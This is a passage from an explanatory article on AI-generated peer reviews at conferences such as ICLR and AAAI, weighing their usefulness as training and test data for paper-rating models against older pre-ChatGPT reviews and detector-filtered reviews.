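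This result is impressive, but it is little evidence about ratings. RapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, so the study compared the advice in reviews rather than their verdicts. It also didn't measure whether the advice led to better papers. The model was carefully instructed and ran at its highest reasoning setting, while a hurried ICLR reviewer might not use AI that way.

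Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite one study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another at a cardiology journal, in which two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

The AAAI conference added an AI review to every paper it sent for full review in its 2026 round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses, in which authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. It also lists weaknesses in the AI reviews, including misread equations and tables and difficulty deciding which problems mattered most.

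The last weakness matters most here because a rating depends on how serious each problem is. Guo's results are consistent with this. On ICLR 2027's four-point scale, the 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while people gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72. AI-written reviews might therefore be good training data for a model that writes criticisms but poor labels for one that gives scores.

### Older reviews as a refuge

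A developer can avoid nearly all AI text by using only reviews written before 2023. At ICLR, this cutoff includes the 2023 round, whose reviewers submitted their initial reviews shortly before ChatGPT came out.

PaperScorer's ICLR collection has 8,219 papers from the 2020 to 2023 rounds, a third of the total. If the image model loses about 3.5 points of accuracy each time its training data halve, training on those rounds alone would lower its accuracy by 5 or 6 points, to about 63 per cent, barely better than the word counts.

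The older papers also rarely cover newer subjects such as test-time scaling. A model trained only on earlier rounds would have to judge such work by standards that reviewers developed for other subjects.

Another option is to keep the recent papers and drop the reviews that a detector flags as fully AI-generated. Pangram has published its results for every ICLR 2026 review, and few papers would lose all their reviews because a typical paper has about four. This would remove the flagged reviews' ratings but not their influence on decisions, because the area chairs had already read them. The filtering would also repeat the detector's mistakes, and there may be many if Sem-Detect's results are more accurate than Pangram's.

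Old reviews are much better as training data than as test data. Language models have had the most time to be trained on them, so scores on a test built from them are the most likely to reflect memory. A trustworthy test needs recent papers and reviewers who are known to have judged them without AI. The ICML survey suggests that asking reviewers not to use AI isn't enough, so a developer would probably have to recruit and supervise the reviewers directly.
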